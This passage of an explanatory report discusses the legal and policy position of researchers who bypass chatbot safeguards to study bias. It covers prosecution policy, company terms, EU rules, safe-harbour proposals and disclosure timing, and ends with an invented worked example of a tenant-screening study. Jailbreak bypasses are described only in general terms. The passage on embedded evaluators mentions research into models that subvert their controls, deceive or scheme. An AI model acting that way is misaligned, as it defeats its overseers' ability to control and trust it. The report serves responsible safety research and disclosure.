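The Justice Department went further in May 2022, when it told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Act for good-faith security research. Its definition of that research closely follows the one in the copyright exemption, including the reference to a "security flaw or vulnerability". The policy doesn't mention biased answers. In its 2024 letter to the Copyright Office, the department's computer crime section said that the copyright exemption might not be broad enough to cover research outside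 security. Since the two definitions are so similar, the charging policy might not cover tests for bias either.

Bypassing a model's safeguards may qualify as security research even if studying its bias doesn't. A researcher who tests whether the safeguards can fail, and reports the weakness so that the company can fix it, is doing something much like ordinary security research. Someone who uses a familiar jailbreak only to collect stereotypes would find that harder to argue.

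Bias researchers may not need the security exception. Under the same policy, breaking a website's terms isn't enough on its own to justify federal charges. One of the policy's examples is creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites. But the policy is only guidance to federal prosecutors, and the department can change it. It also doesn't prevent a company from suing or a state from prosecuting someone under its own computer crime law.

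### What the companies' terms say

Company terms are the clearest restriction on bypassing safeguards. Four of the largest developers have prohibited it in some form, although their exceptions differ. They revise their terms often, so researchers need to check the version in force when they run their tests.

OpenAI's December 2024 terms of use prohibit users from bypassing its protective measures or safety mitigations. Its separate usage policies of January 2025 made an exception for tests that OpenAI supported and for research that followed its publication rules. This exception was unusually helpful because researchers didn't need permission for each study, but anyone relying on it would have had to reconcile it with the flat prohibition in the main terms.

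Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 prohibits intentionally bypassing safeguards to obtain harmful output without the company's prior authorisation. An outside researcher therefore has to ask first, and Anthropic can refuse.

Google's generative AI policy, dated December 2024, prohibits circumventing safety filters but allows Google to make exceptions for educational, scientific or artistic reasons, or when the public benefit outweighs the harm. A bias study could easily fit that description, but the decision is Google's, so a researcher can't be sure of an exception in advance. Turning down filters that Google lets developers adjust, as Khorramrouz and Levy did, is safer because the setting is part of the product.

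Meta's April 2025 acceptable use policy for Llama 4 prohibits intentionally circumventing or removing safety measures, and that clause has no exception for research. Unlike the terms of a hosted service, the policy applies to copies that people run on their own computers, so someone who changes Llama's internal activity to stop it refusing could be in breach. Meta can't switch off a downloaded copy, though, and it would have trouble detecting a test on a private computer unless the researchers published their results.

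Companies rarely need to sue to enforce such terms, since they can close the account. The academics who supported the copyright exemption said that suspensions could cost a researcher hundreds of dollars in lost fees, although Perlmutter noted that they gave no evidence for the figure. Losing access may matter more, because a researcher could also lose the use of the account for other work, and a suspension halfway through a study can leave some groups untested.

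An exemption from section 1201 would not require a company to reopen an account, so some of the same academics have proposed that companies voluntarily offer a safe harbour.

### Protection in the European Union

European law on computer misuse is roughly similar to the rule in *Van Buren*. A 2013 directive requires EU countries to make it a crime to intentionally access a computer system without permission by getting past a security measure, except in minor cases. Its preamble says that breaking a user policy or terms of service shouldn't be the sole basis for prosecution. The directive doesn't say whether a chatbot's refusal training counts as a security measure. Each country also has its own version of the law, so a researcher in Germany can't rely on advice written for one in Ireland.

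The EU's AI Act doesn't give independent researchers a general right to test commercial models. It exempts systems developed solely for scientific research, but that mainly helps people who build their own systems. The European Commission's AI Office can evaluate general-purpose models and appoint independent experts to do so, which gives those experts official authority that a university team acting alone lacks.

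The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with parts of the EU AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security covers the most advanced models. Companies that sign up to this chapter agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to those models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards. They also agree not to take legal action against these evaluators over their tests or findings, as long as the evaluators meet conditions such as not deliberately disrupting the service, not misusing people's data and following the company's disclosure policy.

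Access to a version of a model with few safeguards could be better for bias research than a jailbreak, because researchers could send it exactly the same requests they send to the public version.

But the code was designed for what the Act calls systemic risks, which are large-scale dangers from the most capable models. Every signatory must assess four of them: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Companies must also consider risks to fundamental rights when deciding what else to assess, so serious discrimination could qualify. But a company might reasonably conclude that ordinary stereotyping does not. A company can also choose evaluators using its own published criteria, and it doesn't have to provide this access if it can show that a model is similar to, and at least as safe as, one already assessed.

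OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. The code does not protect a doctoral student who jailbreaks a signatory's chatbot without being accepted as an evaluator.

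## Conditions for responsible testing and disclosure

Some researchers think people should be free to bypass safeguards for research if they follow agreed rules. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that companies make two voluntary promises, one about lawsuits and one about accounts. In return, researchers would accept limits on how they test and when they publish. Companies could still enforce their terms against abusers.

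They have a personal interest in the proposal because they do this kind of research. They know of good-faith researchers who lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, but they withhold most of the details to protect people's anonymity, so outsiders can't check how typical these cases are.

### Protection from lawsuits and suspensions

Under the legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue anyone who does good-faith research and follows its disclosure policy. It would treat the research as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, make no claim under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, and waive any terms that forbid the tests. A company can't promise that nobody will be prosecuted, so the protection covers civil claims only.

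The technical safe harbour protects the researcher's account. The company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith research, let anyone it suspended appeal, and restore accounts it had closed by mistake. It would also promise not to restrict research because the work was against its interests. For someone studying bias, this is probably worth more than the legal promise, since suspension is more likely than legal action.

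Researchers would have to report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They would also have to avoid disrupting the service, and to stop testing if they came across other people's private data. The proposal covers any output that a company's usage policy forbids, so it applies to hate speech as well as security flaws.

In 2024, Meta and Anthropic had safe harbours for security research but reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether the research was in good faith. A company embarrassed by a finding is a poor judge of that. Longpre and colleagues want the decision to depend on whether the researcher followed published rules, something the researcher could prove in court if necessary.

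Court cases are too slow to help researchers whose accounts have been suspended. One proposed alternative is for a university or nonprofit to approve researchers in advance, give them access through its own account and take responsibility for any misuse. Meta has already shared social media data with researchers through the University of Michigan in a similar way. Another proposal is for companies to run an appeals process with published criteria and, ideally, independent reviewers.

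They argue that none of this would help abusers, because only people who had followed the rules could claim protection. That is convincing for lawsuits but less so for account suspensions, since an abuser who pretends to be a researcher might keep an account open for longer while the company investigates. Advance approval reduces that risk.

Companies have adopted only parts of the proposal. After reading an early draft, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "academic model safety research", but Longpre and colleagues thought it was unclear what that covered. Nearly a year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection to outside evaluators.

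In January, HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes for outsiders to report flaws to companies, launched a safe harbour specifically for AI research. This is the closest thing to a common standard. HackerOne says it covers unintended outputs and ways around safety measures. A company that adopts it shouldn't decide alone what counts as good faith, and can't withdraw the protection retroactively.

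However, adopting the safe harbour is optional and doesn't change which products a programme covers, so a company could display the badge and still exclude its chatbot. Some bias studies may not qualify either. CyberScoop describes the framework as covering AI safety and unintended behaviour "that can impact security outcomes", and a stereotype about immigrants may have no effect on security. A researcher who plans to rely on the safe harbour should get written confirmation from the company that it covers bias.

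### Why bias is hard to disclose

Coordinated disclosure works well for most software flaws. A researcher finds a way into a program, tells its maker privately and waits for a patch. Everyone can then check that the old attack no longer works, and the researcher publishes.

Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) explain in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* why this routine doesn't suit many problems with AI. People expect models to make some mistakes, so a single bad answer proves little. Cattell and colleagues compare it to a spam filter missing one email, which is hardly worth reporting, unlike an easy way to get any email past the filter.

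A report of bias can also mislead even if every example in it is real. Suppose a researcher submits 20 hostile answers about Muslims. They suggest bias against Muslims relative to Christians if they came from 100 requests and 100 similar requests about Christians produced none, but not if 10,000 requests about each group produced 20. Cattell and colleagues worry that companies will reject sound reports on statistical grounds that nobody outside the company can verify, and that the public will believe unsound ones.

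To fix a bias, a developer might have to retrain the model, change its instructions or stop offering it for some tasks, and none of these is guaranteed to work. If a hiring gap falls from 8 percentage points to 3, it's hard to say whether the developer has fixed the problem. Developers also change hosted models without telling users which version they are getting, so researchers may be unable to reproduce the original problem or tell when it went away.

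Delaying disclosure also has different consequences for bias than for security flaws. If only one researcher knows about a security flaw, nobody else can exploit it, so a 90-day delay protects users. A model that ranks Muslim applicants lower will keep doing so whether or not anyone knows, so the delay only keeps applicants and employers from finding out.

Cattell and colleagues propose judging a model against its developer's stated intent and scope, and define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside them. If a developer promised that its image generator shows professionals at the demographic rates found in the United States, anyone could test that promise and submit examples that contradict it. If the developer rejected the report, the sender could appeal to an independent panel, which could examine the developer's confidential data. The system would keep the examples and use them to check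 whether the problem returned in later versions.

This would settle some disputes, but it rewards developers for promising little, since a company that described its model as having no protections could put most reports out of scope. To limit this, Cattell and colleagues would automatically bring any sufficiently common use into scope, so if enough customers used a model for hiring, its developer would have to accept reports about hiring. They also suggest that the panel might not recognise a small demographic mismatch if it is within "industry standards", which could excuse a bias because every company has it.

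### Reaching everyone affected

If several models learn the same stereotype from similar text, telling one developer isn't enough. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that the systems asked for different information and often accepted different kinds of problem. One form had 53 fields and another had seven. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports. The survey found little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

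Their solution is a single form that can send a report to dozens of developers, public agencies and databases. It has six required questions and accepts every kind of flaw, including ones that have not yet harmed anyone. This broad scope draws on an earlier paper led by Longpre, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), which HackerOne also lists among the recommendations behind its safe harbour. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) similarly proposes disclosure centres that pass reports to subscribers by subject. Meta, for example, could subscribe to all reports labelled with the name of one of its Llama models.

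A shared form should make reporting easier, but it can't show whether a model is biased or make a developer address the bias. Longpre and colleagues tested prototypes with security researchers and fixed the problems those researchers pointed out, but they leave it to later work to measure whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs. Researchers can tell all affected developers about the bias and give the exact wording of a bypass only to those who need it.

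Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which the nonprofit AI evaluator last updated in August 2026, usefully distinguishes bypasses that work on many dangerous subjects, which it treats as security vulnerabilities, from hate speech, which it treats as a behavioural flaw. For security vulnerabilities, Transluce normally tells the developer first and, if the system is publicly available, publishes within 60 days. For hate speech, it decides case by case whether to give advance notice, based partly on whether a specific fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether secrecy would protect the public.

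A study that bypasses safeguards to measure bias can produce both a working bypass and a measured difference between groups. The researchers could give the developer 60 days to deal with the bypass but publish the difference much sooner, as long as what they publish doesn't reveal how the bypass works.

### Which kinds of permission cover bias

Bias bounties are the only current schemes designed for finding bias. A company or community group invites the public to look for it and rewards the best findings. Cattell and colleagues give two early examples, a 2021 Twitter contest about how its software cropped pictures and a later one organised by the group Queer in AI. Companies have since set up wider bounties for AI flaws, but these often concentrate on security. Google, for instance, takes reports about content violations through a separate channel.

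A bounty tends to attract striking examples, as the Bias-a-Thon did. Organisers could make entries more informative by requiring each to include the same requests about a reference group.

Researcher access programmes can offer free credits or deeper access to a model. They can cover research on bias if the company approves the project, but Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that applicants often received no reply.

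The newest arrangement places outside evaluators inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company began giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, access similar to an employee's. OpenAI began a similar arrangement in November with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the assessments cover alignment (whether models pursue the goals their developers intend), safeguards and monitoring.

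These evaluators are mostly looking for dangers other than bias. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. The earlier outside tests of GPT-5 that OpenAI lists concerned risks such as scheming, laboratory work and cyberattacks.

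Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes work that includes testing safeguards, and bias might come up in those tests. But evaluators may have little freedom to follow up what they find. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complains that OpenAI's assessors have "very narrow scopes" and can't read employees' internal messages. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes the scheme but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI told NPR that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

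| Type of permission | Who can use it | Does it cover bias? |
|---|---|---|
| Bias bounty | Anyone who follows the rules | Yes, for the products included |
| Researcher access programme | Applicants the company accepts | If the company approves the project |
| HackerOne's AI safe harbour | Anyone testing a product that a participating company includes | Probably, but researchers should check |
| Embedded evaluators | Staff of the chosen organisations | Possibly, but it isn't a stated priority |

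Embedded evaluators are unusually well placed to study bias because a company could let them compare versions of a model from before and after safety training. Adding this test to an existing assignment would take far fewer resources than setting up a new scheme.

### Gatekeeping and delay

One objection to requiring permission is that well-known institutions will get most of it. Longpre and colleagues report a "strong impression" among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees helped people get into its programmes. Their evidence comes from informal conversations, but the claim is plausible. Such favouritism would be especially damaging for research on bias, because a disability charity may know better than a famous laboratory which questions to ask but have no contacts at OpenAI.

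One argument is that a safe harbour should protect anyone who follows the rules, wherever they work. Having universities approve researchers in advance partly undermines this, because protection then depends on the university's favouritism instead of the company's. Longpre and colleagues accept that the arrangement would be severely limited if companies chose only a few partners, and they want nonprofits included. An appeals process open to everyone would help people no partner had approved.

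How strictly a company can reasonably vet researchers also depends on what they want to test. It has good reason to be selective about who gets a version with few safeguards, but less reason to demand credentials for testing the public chatbot, since abusers can try the same thing without permission.

Critics also worry that companies will use disclosure rules to delay bad news. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That delay is sensible for a bypass the company can block. But if researchers had to wait until a company fixed a bias, they might never publish.

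A disclosure deadline that applies whether or not the company has fixed anything solves most of this problem. It also helps if the company can't suppress the result. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, although *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that the company can require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Apollo Research has the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI, so readers can at least learn what it couldn't examine.

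Researchers can still sign away their independence in agreements with companies. Transluce's disclosure policy makes an exception for binding agreements that may prevent Transluce from following its usual timetable. Before accepting special access, researchers should insist on a publication date and on the right to say that the company has removed something. Transluce also reserves the right to give no advance notice to developers who don't offer a safe harbour, which gives them a reason to offer one.

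### What to publish

Researchers can release different parts of a study in different ways:

| What they release | What it lets others do | When it is appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Totals for each group, including refusals | Recalculate the disparities | Almost always |
| A few redacted examples | See what the labels mean | When the labelling is open to dispute |
| Exact requests and answers, on application | Check the labels and repeat the test | When the text is abusive or the bypass still works |
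| Everything, after a delay | Repeat the test without applying | When the provider can fix the bypass |
| Everything at once | Repeat the test immediately | When the answers are harmless and the method is well known |

Releasing material to people who apply for it is a good compromise if the researchers publish their criteria and reply to applicants. Otherwise it creates another group of insiders. Longpre and colleagues observe that researchers who lack clear guidance sometimes share their results only with close contacts.

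Ethics boards and conferences leave many choices about testing and disclosure to the researchers. University ethics boards mainly protect people who take part in research, so they can insist on warnings and a right to stop for anyone who labels abusive text. If a program does all the labelling, a board may decide that the study has no human participants and that releasing its data is outside the board's remit. Conferences commonly ask authors to discuss the risks of their work, but that discussion doesn't settle whether to publish a working bypass. Longpre and colleagues report that researchers differ widely on whether to warn companies and whether to release their requests. It is therefore best for researchers to write a release plan before seeing the results, when they are less tempted to publish the most shocking examples.

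### A study from design to publication

Suppose a developer releases an open-weight model and several software firms adapt it to help landlords screen tenants. A university team wants to know whether the model treats Syrian applicants worse than Canadian ones. The study and its numbers are invented.

The team first tests the model without bypassing its safeguards. They write 1,000 rental applications, make a Syrian and a Canadian version of each, and ask the model to answer only "accept" or "reject". Because the answers are one word, nobody has to read abuse, and the team doesn't need a judge model to label them.

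| | Syrian | Canadian |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Model refuses to answer | 400 | 100 |
| Model accepts the applicant | 510 | 810 |
| Model rejects the applicant | 90 | 90 |

The model rejected 9% of each group, but its refusals could be hiding a large difference. If it had rejected every applicant it refused to judge, the rates would have been 49% for Syrians and 19% for Canadians. The true gap could be anything from 10 points in favour of Syrian applicants to 40 points against them. Had the model refused only ten requests per group, the gap would have been at most 1 point in either direction, and the team would have stopped there.

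The missing answers matter because the firms may have trained their versions to refuse less. Testing the firms' products would be the most direct way to find out, so the team asks them for permission. It also asks the developer for a version with weaker safeguards. Neither the firms nor the developer agrees within 30 days. The team then checks that the licence allows this research and runs the public version on its own computers.

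Next, the team chooses two bypasses whose side effects other researchers have studied. It decides in advance to report a bias only if both show a gap of at least 5 points in the same direction.

The team runs each bypass on all 2,000 requests, including those the model had already answered, to see whether the bypass changes those answers. With the first method, rejections among the already answered requests rise from 90 to 93 for Syrians and from 90 to 92 for Canadians, so the method seems to add little bias. It might still distort the answers to requests the model had refused, which the team can't check in the same way.

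Of the 400 refused Syrian applications, the model now judges 360 and rejects 108. Of the 100 refused Canadian ones, it judges 90 and rejects 9. The team adds these to the original answers and calculates the lowest and highest possible rates, depending on the cases that are still missing:

| | Syrian | Canadian |
|---|---|---|
| Rejections in total | 198 | 99 |
| Still unanswered | 40 | 10 |
| Possible rejection rate | 19.8% to 23.8% | 9.9% to 10.9% |

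The gap against Syrian applicants is now between 8.9 and 13.9 points, and chance could shift either end of that range by roughly another 3 points in either direction. The second bypass gives a similar result. The team can say that this version of the model rejects Syrian applicants more often when a bypass overcomes its refusals, but it hasn't tested the firms' products and can't say that they do the same.

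The team sends the developer and the firms the results and 500 of the 1,000 applications, and withholds the other 500 to test any fix. Only the developer gets the exact wording of the bypasses.

It gives everyone 30 days to point out errors and then publishes the gap, whether or not anyone has fixed it. Waiting the usual 90 days could harm more applicants. If the firms' products had a 10-point gap and screened 2,000 Syrian applicants a month, each month of delay would lead to about 200 extra rejections that the applicants had no reason to question.

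The paper includes every one-word answer and the refusals for each group, since none of this would help an abuser. It describes the bypasses only in general terms, because the developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. People can apply for the wording if they explain what they want to test and agree not to republish it, and the team promises to reply within two weeks. If the team had asked the model for insults instead, it would have published the totals and kept the answers private.

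Four months later, the developer releases a new version and announces it has fixed the problem. The team retests both versions with the one bypass that still works on both. The gap has fallen from 11 points to 1 on the 500 applications the developer had seen, but only from 11 to 9 on the other 500. The team publishes these figures and tells the firms that the new version is still likely to treat Syrian applicants worse.
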